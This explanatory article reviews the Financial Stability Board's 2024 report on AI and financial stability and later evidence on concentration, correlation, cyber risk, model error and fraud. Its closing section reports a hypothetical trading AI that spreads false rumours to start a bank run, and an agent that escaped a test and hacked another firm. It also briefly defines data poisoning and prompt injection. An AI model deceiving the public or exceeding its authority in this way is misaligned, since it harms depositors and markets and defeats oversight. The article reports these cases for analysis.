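# The Financial Stability Board's 2024 report on artificial intelligence and financial stability

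## What is the report, and what evidence did its authors have?

On 14 November 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how the spread of AI through banks, insurers and investment firms could affect the financial system as a whole. The FSB, whose secretariat is in Basel, Switzerland, is an international body that monitors the global financial system and coordinates the authorities that regulate it. According to the report's press release (FSB, 2024), the FSB's members are national authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, international financial institutions, international groupings of regulators for particular sectors, and committees of central bank experts. The FSB also consults about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups.

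The FSB's decisions are not binding. According to a notice at the front of the report, its activities create no legal rights or obligations. Bank supervisors can ignore an FSB recommendation, and those who agree with it have to put it into force under national law. The report's influence therefore depends on persuasion, so its evidence matters more than it would if the FSB could issue rules.

A bank run illustrates the FSB's main technical terms. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends most of the money out for years. That mismatch is a *vulnerability*, a weakness that builds up in the financial system and can turn a shock into a disruption of the system. It does no harm in normal times, but a rumour of losses can make depositors rush to withdraw their money before others do. To pay them, the bank has to sell its bonds and loans cheaply, and it may fail even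 if the rumour was false. *Systemic risk* is the risk that the trouble spreads beyond that one bank, for instance because other banks hold the same bonds, which are now worth less, and their depositors begin to worry too. *Financial stability* is the system's capacity to absorb such shocks without disruption severe enough to harm the real economy, for instance by cutting off credit to sound businesses.

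The FSB could be right about AI even without an AI-driven crisis, because a vulnerability can exist for years before a shock exposes it. The FSB words most of its claims with "could" or "may". Outsiders can check whether the conditions behind those claims hold, above all how widely financial firms use AI and how much depends on it.

### A second look at the subject

The FSB had published one earlier report on the subject, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017). It called that report "necessarily a horizon-scanning piece" because many applications were new and data on their use were largely unavailable. To inform the report, it had held two workshops, in San Francisco and Basel, whose participants included seven financial institutions, six AI firms and three large technology companies. The 2017 report contains much of the later analysis in outline, including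 concerns about dependence on outside suppliers, unexpected links between firms that use the same data, and models that nobody can audit.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2024 financial firms had begun to try out generative AI, which produces new text, images, code or other content. The FSB said it returned to the subject because AI had been adopted more widely and its uses had become more varied.

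For the new report, the FSB drew on its member authorities' experience, a review of existing research, and a series of meetings with industry and others. It does not list a new survey of financial firms among its methods. The best documented meeting was a roundtable the FSB held in Paris on 22 May 2024 with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body for economic policy. *OECD – FSB Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Finance* (2024) summarises the discussion, which was held behind closed doors under the Chatham House Rule, so participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Banks described using generative AI internally to summarise, translate and look things up. Asset managers and securities firms reported that they often tried AI on a problem and then dropped it as unsuitable. Overall, participants concluded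 that AI in finance "does not seem transformational at present".

This testimony is useful, but readers cannot trace it to a firm or test it. Companies also have some reason to sound careful in front of their regulators. According to the same summary, authorities were struggling to collect the data they needed to form their own view.

### What drove adoption

The FSB divided the causes of AI adoption into supply (what technology made possible) and demand (what firms wanted from it). It judged that supply accounted for most of the change since 2017.

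The largest technical advance was the transformer, the design behind large language models. Earlier language software turned each word into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, which worked badly for words like "interest", which can mean attentiveness or the price of a loan. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to interpret each word in light of the rest of the text, so it can distinguish between such meanings. It also saves time by processing a text in parallel instead of one word after another. Better graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once, made it affordable to train larger models on more data.

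Changes in how firms obtain technology also encouraged adoption. Through cloud computing, a bank can rent computing power and storage from a supplier instead of owning the machines. It can also use a pre-trained model, which a technology firm has already trained for general use, either as it stands or adapted with the bank's own data. This spares the bank the cost of training a model from scratch, which the FSB considered prohibitive for most non-specialists in the case of large language models. The FSB also saw obstacles to adoption. Skilled staff were scarce and expensive, and a firm may hesitate to rely on a model whose workings it cannot explain.

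Even the evidence on cloud adoption was of mixed quality. The FSB cited a 2021 survey of 1,300 financial firms, 83% of which had adopted some form of cloud computing. Google, which sells cloud services, conducted the survey with the Harris Poll. Another of the FSB's sources put the share of cloud adoption in "business-critical" areas at around 17% in 2020 and 32% in 2023, but did not define "business-critical".

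The FSB found the same three motives behind firms' demand for AI as in 2017. First, firms hoped to profit from lower costs, better-targeted products and better control of risk. Second, they wanted cheaper ways to comply with regulation. In 2022, UK firms named compliance, including checks on money laundering and customers' identity, as the most critical area for machine learning. Third, firms feared that rivals would leave them behind, and the FSB thought this competitive pressure was perhaps the most influential motive.

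### What firms used it for

Most uses of AI in finance in 2024 were internal or for compliance, and few brought in new revenue. Banks used it to screen transactions for fraud and money laundering. Lenders used unstructured data in credit scoring, which may help customers with little or no borrowing history, and insurers used machine learning to price policies and handle claims. Some trading firms used language models to assess market sentiment from company earnings calls, which older software had done by counting words. Supervisors were adopting similar tools to review inspection documents and company filings.

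The firms were more careful with generative AI. Many told the FSB that they preferred simpler models they could interpret, and "co-pilot" applications that support human decisions instead of replacing them. Work on software code was among the most promising uses, and the FSB noted that it also meant smaller firms that had lacked engineers could now build older kinds of AI, such as fraud detectors, themselves.

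The FSB thought that internal, back-office applications, such as working out how much capital a bank must hold, might matter more to the wider system than the customer-facing ones that attract attention. A year later, in a Helsinki presentation titled *AI and Financial Stability*, Sibel Oezcan of the FSB secretariat (2025) still described most adoption as back-office use, with customer-facing use growing.

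### How many firms used it

On the basic question of how many financial firms used AI, the FSB had two main sources, and they pointed in opposite directions.

The evidence included two voluntary surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's regulator of firms' conduct. The share of respondents adopting machine learning rose from 67% in 2019 to 72% in 2022. But 63% of firms did not respond in 2019 and 58% did not in 2022, and those that did were disproportionately large. The FSB acknowledged these limits in a footnote and warned against treating the sample as representative. If 42% of firms responded in 2022 and 72% of those were adopters, the known adopters made up about 30% of the firms surveyed. The true share could have been anywhere from 30%, if none of the firms that did not respond were adopters, to 88%, if all of them were, so the rise of five percentage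 points is very weak evidence that adoption grew across all the firms surveyed.

The 72% also seems to include firms that had not started. In the next survey in the series, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England restated the 2022 result as 58% of firms using the technology and a further 14% planning to. Those two figures add up to the FSB's 72%. (That 58% of respondents used machine learning and 58% of firms failed to respond is a coincidence.)

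The FSB's other source was a US Census Bureau survey of the whole economy. Its June 2024 estimate of AI adoption was 4.7% of all firms, and the rate in finance was higher but below 6.7%. This survey could instead understate AI use, because small firms weigh heavily in its nationally representative sample and its question at that time was about AI "in producing goods or services". A bank that used AI only to summarise documents or search its own files might reasonably have answered no, even though these were among the most common uses of generative AI that banks described to the FSB.

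The FSB called the resulting evidence mixed and suggested that competition might be distorting it, since firms feel pressure to be seen to adopt AI. It also noted that national authorities mostly had irregularly collected information about narrow groups of firms, and knew even less about lightly regulated ones.

These figures are now out of date. The Bank of England published its 2024 survey a week after the FSB's report, and found that 75% of 118 responding firms were using AI. In the latest survey, which the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October 2026, the figure was 86% of 196 responding firms, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators cautioned that the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed, which limits comparison with earlier years.

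The American series has a sharper break. The Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 and now asks about AI "in any business function", as it explains in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% of businesses answered yes. The share was 4.7% in June 2024, but part of the increase comes from the broader question rather than the spread of AI. Both figures cover the whole economy, not just finance.

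Different kinds of survey also still produce very different results. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which 21% of financial and real estate firms had adopted AI, months after the Bank of England's survey put the figure at 75%. Firm size explains much of the difference, since large firms across the economy adopt AI at more than twice the rate of small ones. This makes the voluntary surveys somewhat more useful for the FSB's purposes, because a sample full of big banks, though unrepresentative of the typical firm, better covers the firms where a failure would do the most damage.

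Neither kind of headline figure measures how much depends on the AI. A firm counts as a user whether it has one chatbot for its staff or fifty models setting prices. The UK surveys give more detail on this than the FSB had. In 2024, firms rated 62% of their AI applications as having low importance to the business and 16% as having high importance. They counted both language models and long-established statistical methods as AI. The most common type, at 32% of applications, was gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees.

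By October 2026, the caution about generative AI that the FSB had described was fading, at least in the volume of use. Generative AI accounted for 56% of the AI systems that UK firms reported. Among the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive steps such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

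### The central claim

The FSB named four main vulnerabilities: dependence on a few outside suppliers, market correlation, cyber attacks, and model risk together with poor data and governance. It also warned of fraud, disinformation and misaligned AI systems, its term for systems that do not work as intended or within legal, regulatory and ethical limits. It said the vulnerabilities "are not unique to AI", but that wider use of AI by financial firms could make them matter more for financial stability. Banks dealt with suppliers, faulty models and theft long before machine learning, so the first part of that claim is easy to accept. The second part depends on how far AI has entered the critical work of large firms, where the FSB's data were weakest.

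## How could shared suppliers and similar models spread trouble?

Two of the four vulnerabilities the FSB identified arise because financial firms use the same suppliers or similar models. The FSB discussed the first as *service provider concentration*. If many banks rent the same AI model, a technical failure at the company that runs it can interrupt them all at once. The FSB discussed the second as *market correlation*. Banks that use similar models to judge prices and borrowers can all make the same mistake, even when the technology is working properly.

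### The supply chain

A bank that uses an AI assistant also depends on companies it has no contract with. In a follow-up report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the FSB divided the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. It took this scheme from Gambacorta and Shreeti, two economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025) summarizes their work and gives market shares for several layers.

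Nvidia holds over 90% of the market for the specialised chips that AI needs. It entered early, and programmers have standardised on CUDA, software that comes only with Nvidia's chips. In cloud computing, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud have nearly three-quarters of the global market, and customers who want to leave face fees for moving their data out. Training data are less concentrated, but firms with many users have a growing advantage, because their users generate data that can improve the service and attract more users. More than 300 pre-trained models are on the market, though only a handful of firms produce them. Competition among applications varies by product. ChatGPT had 60% of the chatbot market in 2024.

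Concentration is highest in chips, as the FSB found, but a failure at a cloud or model provider would probably affect a bank sooner, because it can stop the bank's software within minutes. If chip production stopped, existing data centres would keep running, and the harm would come through shortages and higher prices.

### One outage, several banks

The risk a supplier poses to the financial system depends on more than its market share. The FSB proposed in 2025 that authorities also ask whether the service is critical, how easily firms can replace it, and how quickly it can recover. A *critical service* is one whose failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, critical operations or ability to meet key legal obligations.

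Suppose a model provider goes down for two days. Bank A uses the model to summarise documents, so its staff go back to reading them in full. Bank B uses it to check payments for signs of money laundering. The service is critical for Bank B because it may not release payments unchecked, and a queue builds up within hours. Bank C uses the model for the same checks but has kept a rival's model tested and ready, so it switches over the same morning. Bank D has never dealt with the provider, but its fraud-detection software comes from a vendor that built the product on the same model. Bank D may not learn of this until the software stops working.

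The outage becomes systemic if enough large banks are in the position of Bank B or Bank D. Other firms then do not receive money they are expecting, and some of them need it to make their own payments. If the outage comes from a fault in the cloud platform that runs the model, or from a cyber attack on it, Bank C's backup may fail as well, because the rival's model may run on the same platform.

Authorities find this test hard to apply from outside because the same service can be trivial at one bank and critical at another, and a bank's reliance on it can change from year to year. Replacing a model also requires new testing as well as a new contract, since a different model will answer the same instructions differently. However, a large supplier may be more reliable than anything a small bank could build, and the FSB accepted that close ties with one provider can sometimes improve resilience.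 It also warned that using too many providers can make a firm's systems too complex to manage.

### Will the market become more concentrated?

In 2024 the FSB listed forces that could make the market for language models more or less concentrated. Training a model from scratch is expensive, and scarce chips favour companies that already have them. Large technology firms have bought stakes in the leading AI developers, and some supply several layers of the AI supply chain. Demand for models that combine text, images, audio and video could also favour the biggest developers. Free downloadable models, more efficient designs than the transformer, more competition in chips and demand for specialised models would tend to reduce concentration.

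The FSB's 2025 case study had more on *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the numerical values that the model learned in training so that a bank can run a copy on its own machines. The FSB's main example was R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In July 2025, six of the top 25 models on LMArena, a public ranking, had open licences, though the FSB noted that closed models were still more widely used. A bank with its own copy can keep using the model if the developer's servers fail, but it still needs chips, and many banks will rent those from the same cloud companies.

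The case study was less encouraging on *vertical integration*, in which one company supplies several layers. The company's combined package can be cheaper and faster, but a customer who takes all of it has more to replace when something goes wrong. The FSB thought AI agents could increase this reliance because developers design them to connect with many of a firm's other tools.

Later evidence supports the concern about integration. In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, BIS economists Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) used company filings to count the layers of the AI supply chain in which the largest listed American AI firms operate. The average rose from two in the early 2000s to between three and four in recent years. These firms also accounted for nearly 70% of recent investment deals in AI models. They currently compete fiercely with one another, but the economists cite research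 showing that innovative industries tend to go through intense competition, lose many of their firms and end up more concentrated.

### How much do banks depend on outside suppliers?

Some of the best public figures on firms' dependence on suppliers come from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Outside suppliers had implemented 33% of firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The regulators also asked firms to name their top three providers of models, cloud services and data. The three leading model providers made up 44% of all those named, up from 18% in 2022. The share was 73% for cloud services, somewhat lower than in 2022, and 33% for data, up from 25%.

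These shares are based on mentions rather than spending or use, so a provider that helps a bank draft job advertisements counts as much as one that runs its fraud checks.

Firms rated 16% of their third-party uses as highly material, the same share as for AI uses in general. This implies that only about 5% of all reported AI uses were both third-party and highly material. That is a small share to create a systemic risk, but many of those uses were in IT operations and in risk and compliance, where a failure can disrupt the rest of a firm. Each firm also rated the importance of a use only to its own business, and could not judge what would happen if its competitors lost the same service on the same day.

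Dependence on outside suppliers has probably grown since then. Pre-trained general models accounted for 17% of AI uses in 2024, and by the October 2026 survey generative AI made up more than half of firms' AI systems, though the two figures are not directly comparable. Few financial firms train such models themselves, so much of the new technology probably came from outside suppliers.

### How firms could come to think alike

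An open-weight model protects a bank from its supplier's outages but not from making the same mistakes as other banks, because banks running private copies of one model will still tend to get the same answers.

The FSB described four ways firms could come to rely on similar models and data. Firms may copy their competitors' choices, which is a form of herding. Network effects may draw them to the same model if it improves as more people use it. They may also have few good enough models to choose from. Finally, developers often do not disclose their training data, so two firms can buy different products without knowing that both were trained on the same sources. Customising a model with a bank's own data leaves its core unchanged, and most language models share the transformer design and have learned partly from the same collections of web pages.

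In trading, similar models could lead many firms to sell at once. Suppose many firms' models classify an ambiguous announcement as bad news. The firms send sell orders within the same few seconds and find few buyers, because the likely buyers use similar models. The price falls sharply, which triggers further automatic sales by firms that have set limits on their losses. The result can be a *flash crash*, a very fast and deep fall that may reverse within minutes. In a longer episode, the market runs short of liquidity, meaning that owners can sell only at a much lower price.

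Trading firms can halt their own automated systems with a "kill switch". This is sensible for one firm, but if many firms do it at the same time while prices are falling, they withdraw the buy orders that would have slowed the fall.

The same thing can happen more slowly outside trading. Lenders with similar credit models may turn away the same borrowers in the same month. Companies increasingly use semi-automated software to manage their cash, and if it reacts to the same news about a bank, the companies may withdraw their deposits together.

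Exchanges already have a partial defence in *circuit breakers*, which pause trading when prices move beyond a set limit and give people time to check automated decisions. The FSB thought that circuit breakers and transparency rules could also reduce the risk from AI. But pausing trading on an exchange does not stop depositors from withdrawing their money from a bank or lenders from refusing loans.

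### An illustration in numbers

The FSB did not quantify the effect of similar models. The following illustration is not in its report.

Suppose that N firms each estimate the value of an asset, and that each firm's error has variance s², so that s is the typical size of an error. The correlation between any two firms' errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The market's error is roughly the average of the firms' errors. To find its variance, add the N individual variances to the N(N − 1) covariances between firms, each equal to rs², and divide by N²:

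variance of the average error = s²(1/N + (1 − 1/N)r)

With 100 firms and s = 1, the standard deviation of the average error is 0.10 if r = 0, because most of the individual mistakes cancel out. The standard deviation rises to 0.55 at r = 0.3 and to 1 at r = 1, where the average error varies as much as a single firm's. The FSB made the same point when it repeated a 2017 warning that a shock could hit firms with the same models and data as if they were a single institution.

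Even a moderate correlation between firms' errors removes most of the benefit of having many firms. At a correlation of 0.3, errors across a hundred firms cancel out about as well as they would across three independent ones, and even with a thousand firms the standard deviation is still 0.55.

The best reply to the FSB's concern is that a shared model may be more accurate than the methods it replaces. In the formula, if firms start at s = 1 and r = 0.3 and all adopt one model with s = 0.45, the typical market error falls from 0.55 to 0.45 even though the correlation rises to 1. So the effect of AI depends on how similar firms' judgements were beforehand and how much more accurate they become. The formula leaves out forced selling, though, which can turn a moderate error into a crash.

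### Does it happen in real markets?

The FSB expected language models to have a "minimal" effect on market correlations if firms use them mainly for internal tasks such as drafting documents and finding information. It added that AI could even reduce correlations by helping investment firms build strategies tailored to each client.

Financial firms still used AI mainly internally in 2024, and UK firms reported that only 2% of their AI uses made fully autonomous decisions. This may soon change. In its 2026 response to a parliamentary committee, the Bank of England said AI adoption was moving into areas that matter more for financial stability, such as credit risk assessment.

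In October 2025 the FSB acknowledged there was "still little empirical evidence" that AI-driven correlations affect markets. This is weak reassurance, because the effect would be hard to detect. Trades carry no label showing whether AI was involved, and two funds may sell the same share because both correctly understood the same bad news.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, got around the labelling problem by comparing trading in American shares during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. An outage takes the tool away from everyone, usually for reasons unrelated to the stock market. If trading changes when ChatGPT fails, investors were probably using it.

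Trading volume fell during the outages. According to the paper's abstract, it fell more for companies that had just released news and for those with more short-term institutional investors. Prices also became less volatile, and individual trades moved them less. The researchers interpreted this as a temporary loss of well-informed trading. They also found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run.

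This evidence bears on both of the FSB's concerns. It shows that an outage at a single model provider can noticeably affect the American stock market, although the effect was a quieter market, not a crisis. The evidence on correlation is less conclusive. Volatility may have fallen without ChatGPT because its users normally bring information into prices, or because they normally trade in the same direction. The long-run result favours the first explanation, but the study does not measure how similar the users' trades were. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, a 2026 conference presentation, Xiaoxue He still described the possible harm from retail investors' use of generative AI as "largely unexplored", and cited surveys in which more than 40% of retail investors used it for investment decisions.

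The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann are more pessimistic, arguing that AI will probably make future crises more intense because it reacts so quickly to shocks. In a crisis, the firms that sell or withdraw first do best, so each has a reason to act quickly even though this endangers all of them together. People who take a day to decide leave time for a central bank to lend or for better news to arrive, but software may act too soon for either. The argument is based on incentives, and there has been no crisis to test it against. It concerns the severity of crises more than their frequency.

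### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of detecting AI in real trading data. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), who both work in the US Federal Reserve System, repeated a 2009 experiment, replacing the 32 financial professionals in it with language models. They used two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

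Each trader sees the price of one asset, the history of earlier trades and a private signal about whether the asset's value has risen or fallen. The signal is right 70% of the time. A trader *herds* by following earlier trades regardless of the private signal. In one version of the experiment, herding can be the most profitable choice because the price responds slowly to trades. It responds slowly because the market maker who sets it does not know whether there has been any news, while informed traders do.

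The following results for that version come from a June 2026 presentation by Hansen and Lee. The last column shows results for models given extra guidance on maximising profit.

| Share of decisions | Human professionals | AI models | AI models with profit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the private signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Herded | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |

Without guidance, the models never herded, which suggests that AI traders might produce fewer bubbles than people do. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports similar evidence from a separate experiment. Language models kept prices close to the asset's underlying value in a classic laboratory market where human traders tend to create bubbles.

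But the models in Hansen and Lee's experiment avoided herding by making a mistake. In one round, the price was 62 and most earlier traders had bought. A Claude model calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would buy after the good signal and sell after the bad one. Its calculation left out the earlier trades. With them included, the asset was worth 96 or 83, so buying was right in both cases.

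The mistake lowered the models' payoffs: guidance on profit raised their average expected payoff from 3.80 to 14.95 in the experiment's currency. A trading firm would have good reason to give its models such guidance, so the 47.4% herding rate recorded with it may better predict commercial use. Hansen and Lee point out that herding is not always harmful, since depositors who flee an insolvent bank discipline it. But herding can also speed up price falls and fire sales.

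The experiment also tests something narrower than the FSB's concern. Hansen and Lee studied whether traders imitate one another, and explicitly set aside the risk that many firms use the same model. Their data still contain a hint about that risk. Without guidance, three of the four models followed their private signal every time, so two copies of any one of these models would always have made the same trade if given the same signal. The human professionals were far less predictable. The experiment gave each trader a separate signal, but real trading firms often subscribe to the same news services.

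The models could also make the same mistakes as each other. When the researchers labelled good news green and bad news red, the models followed their signals in 98.5% of decisions. When the colours were swapped, the share fell to 50.8%, and in a quarter of decisions the models traded against what both signals meant. If many firms shared a model with a quirk like this, their errors would not cancel out. All four models are now old. A more capable one might take the earlier trades into account without guidance, which would make it a better trader but also more likely to herd.

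## How could cyber attacks, model errors and fraud threaten the whole system?

Problems with shared suppliers or similar models can affect many firms at once, whereas cyber attacks, model errors and fraud usually begin at one firm. Most of the harm stays at that firm, which loses money, compensates its customers and repairs its systems. The harm spreads if other firms need a service that the damaged firm can no longer provide, if they have the same weakness, or if the public starts to doubt firms that look similar.

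### Cyber attacks

In 2024 the FSB expected generative AI to make attackers more capable. A criminal who writes poor English can use it to fake a convincing email from a bank's chief executive, and one who cannot program can get help writing malicious software. The FSB also cited research in which language models hacked websites without human direction.

Banks' own use of AI gives attackers more targets. In *data poisoning*, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, so that a fraud detector, for example, treats a certain kind of theft as normal. In *prompt injection*, an attacker feeds a language model instructions that make it misbehave, for instance by revealing confidential information. Attackers can also reach a bank through its suppliers, whose defences may be weaker.

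The danger a cyber attack poses to the financial system depends on its target. If thieves copy a mid-sized bank's customer records, the bank faces fines and angry customers, but payments continue. The FSB was more concerned about attacks on central banks, the largest firms, critical suppliers and market infrastructure (such as the systems that settle payments and trades), because other firms cannot easily replace their services.

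An attack that destroys records could be worse than one that interrupts a service. In *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, Martin (2026) describes a worst-case scenario from Britain's National Risk Register in which attackers overwrite the data on a financial institution's hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years. People who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw their money on a large scale, including from banks that the attackers had not attacked.

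Banks also use AI to spot unusual activity on their networks, and it can speed up their response to an attack. In a survey of the Global Cyber Resilience Group, a body of central bank cybersecurity experts, most respondents expected generative AI to bring more benefits than risks for cybersecurity. The FSB nevertheless thought attackers might gain more in the short run, because banks were adopting the technology cautiously and criminals had no such reason to wait. Both views can be right, since the FSB's claim was only about the short run. The experts were also judging tools they might use themselves, and central bank cyber experts had separately reported concerns about their institutions' skills and equipment.

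### The warning of August 2026

Two years later, Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, warned the G20 group of large economies about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) called frontier AI's potential effect on cyber risk the "most immediate concern".

Bailey wrote that frontier AI may be able "materially to alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", according to *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026). The economics matter because finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software used to take skilled people a long time, so attackers had reason to save the effort for rich targets. If a model can do the work cheaply, small banks and obscure suppliers become worth attacking too. Bailey thought the danger to confidence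 was greatest where many firms depend on the same few suppliers. He also warned that a country with weak defences could cause problems for other countries.

He asked firms to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once and to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal". That means rebuilding them on empty machines, in case attackers have corrupted everything already installed.

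The evidence of new hacking capabilities was stronger than the evidence of damage. Anthropic had unveiled Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills, in April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of the risks. Software companies were issuing more patches to repair flaws. But Martin reported that when Bailey's letter appeared, nobody had yet seen the newly disclosed flaws being widely exploited.

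### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, separate faults hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that the US government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the faults.

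The JPMorgan fault shows how trouble at one bank can affect others. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) described complaints from thousands of customers at several large banks. U.S. Bank's systems were working, but it warned that payments to other institutions through Zelle, a payment service that large American banks own, might arrive late. Zelle's network was also working, and the delays came from banks at the other end of the payments. JPMorgan fixed the fault, which it blamed on a software bug, and told customers throughout that they still had access to their money. A bank could not give that assurance if an attack destroyed its account records.

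AI may have contributed indirectly to one of the other outages. AI tools are finding flaws in widely used software, and organisations are hurrying to install the patches. According to a Google report that Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite, attackers use language models to work out from a patch which flaw it repairs. Anyone who has not yet installed the patch is then an easier target. But a patch can break other software, so a careful bank tests it first, which takes time.

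The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the NSA's outage on patching. He said some systems had failed to restart after they were patched following an October alert about PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The NSA said only that the outage happened during scheduled routine maintenance. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause.

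The mechanism is plausible and could affect many banks together, although one official's account of one outage is weak evidence of a wider pattern. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, with no attacker involved. Bailey had told firms to expect "a higher volume of vulnerabilities and a faster pace of patching". If AI makes urgent updates more frequent, banks will more often install the same new code within days of each other.

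### Model errors

Faulty models cost banks money long before generative AI. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, which it was able to absorb. Its own inquiry found that a new model, run partly on spreadsheets with a formula error, had understated the risk. Before the 2008 crisis, banks, investors and rating agencies relied on models that underestimated how many American mortgages could default together. That error was far more dangerous because so many institutions had bought securities relying on those models.

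A bank's main protection is *validation*, in which people who did not build a model check its reasoning, data and results. The FSB argued that AI makes each of these checks harder.

With a simple credit model, a validator can see how much a missed payment lowers an applicant's score and ask whether that is sensible. A large neural network may combine thousands of inputs in ways that nobody can put into words. The validator can still test it on examples, but may not learn why it fails or where it will fail next. The FSB added that complexity makes it hard to find independent people who know enough to challenge a model's developers.

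Undisclosed training data also make a language model's forecasts hard to test. Suppose a bank tests whether a model would have predicted the market panic of March 2020 by giving it news from February 2020 and asking for a forecast. If the training data included later articles about the panic, an accurate forecast may come from those articles rather than from the February news. The bank cannot rule this out unless the developer discloses the training data.

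The results of language models are also harder to score. A bank can compare a model's predictions of default with the defaults that follow and calculate an error rate. A language model produces text, and it may *hallucinate*, which means it produces false statements that sound confident. A summary of a loan file can be accurate except for one invented figure, so someone has to check it against the original. If staff check a random sample of 200 summaries and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence), or 1,500 in every 100,000 summaries.

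A model's errors may stay hidden for years and then appear in a crisis, because conditions differ from those in its training data. Data from a period of rising property prices contain few examples of borrowers who owe more than their homes are worth. A model trained on them will still estimate losses when prices fall, but the estimate may be far too low. The FSB worried that staff would struggle to diagnose and correct an opaque model quickly during a crisis. If several banks then announced unexpected losses, investors might also stop trusting the figures of banks whose models were sound.

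The FSB noted that regulated firms remain responsible for their models when they use AI. Its main American reference was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued in 2011, six years before the transformer was invented. Under such standards, a bank should assess the quality of a model's data, but it cannot fully do so if the supplier keeps the data secret. When the FSB surveyed its members in early 2025, only a limited number of authorities had issued guidance specifically on the governance of AI models.

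### Fraud and disinformation

Generative AI can imitate a customer's voice to get past a bank's security checks, or produce a photograph of damage to support a false insurance claim. Criminals can also impersonate a company's managers using *deepfakes*, which are realistic artificial images, video or audio of real people. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be senior colleagues.

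The FSB expected fraudsters to have the advantage in the short run, as in cybersecurity, because tools for detecting AI-generated content were immature and hard to deploy. Victims of all kinds of internet crime reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2024, a third more than for 2023. The total does not measure how much AI contributed, and many victims never report their losses.

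Even so, fraud is the least convincing of these threats to the whole system. The FBI's figure is less than a third of JPMorgan's profit in the same year, and the losses are spread across many victims. Fraud would become systemic only if it grew enough to make people stop trusting remote payments or identity checks. The FSB predicted only "non-trivial effects on certain aspects of financial systems".

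Disinformation is more dangerous because a false story can cause losses far larger than the cost of spreading it. As an example from markets, the FSB cited a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, probably made with AI, which circulated in May 2023. The S&P 500 index of American shares fell by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, after officials denied the story.

A false report moved the market much further in April 2025, when a headline about a 90-day pause in American tariffs sent share prices sharply upwards until the White House denied it. The story spread through ordinary text posts and news feeds, without a deepfake. The closest precedents for a bank run also involve rumours spread by people. In 2019 false WhatsApp messages about Metro Bank, a British lender, brought worried customers to its branches, but the bank survived. These cases suggest that convincing images matter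 less than timing and a story people are ready to believe. AI could still make such stories cheaper to produce in large numbers and to adapt for different audiences.

A bank run is also harder to reverse than a fall in share prices, because the first withdrawals weaken the bank even if the rumour was false. The FSB pointed out that transferring money between institutions is becoming easier, which gives a bank less time to deny a rumour.

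### Misaligned systems

AI could also spread disinformation without anyone telling it to. The FSB cites a hypothetical case from Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. A firm tells an AI system to maximise its trading profit. The system *shorts* a bank's shares, borrowing and selling them so that it profits if it can buy them back for less. It then spreads false rumours about the bank to start a run, and the share price falls. The system has achieved its goal, but its designers failed to specify everything it must not do in pursuing it.

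This would require an AI system that can both trade and publish, and supervision too weak to stop it. Few financial firms reported giving agents broad autonomy in 2026, but AI systems have already exceeded their authority outside finance. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026).

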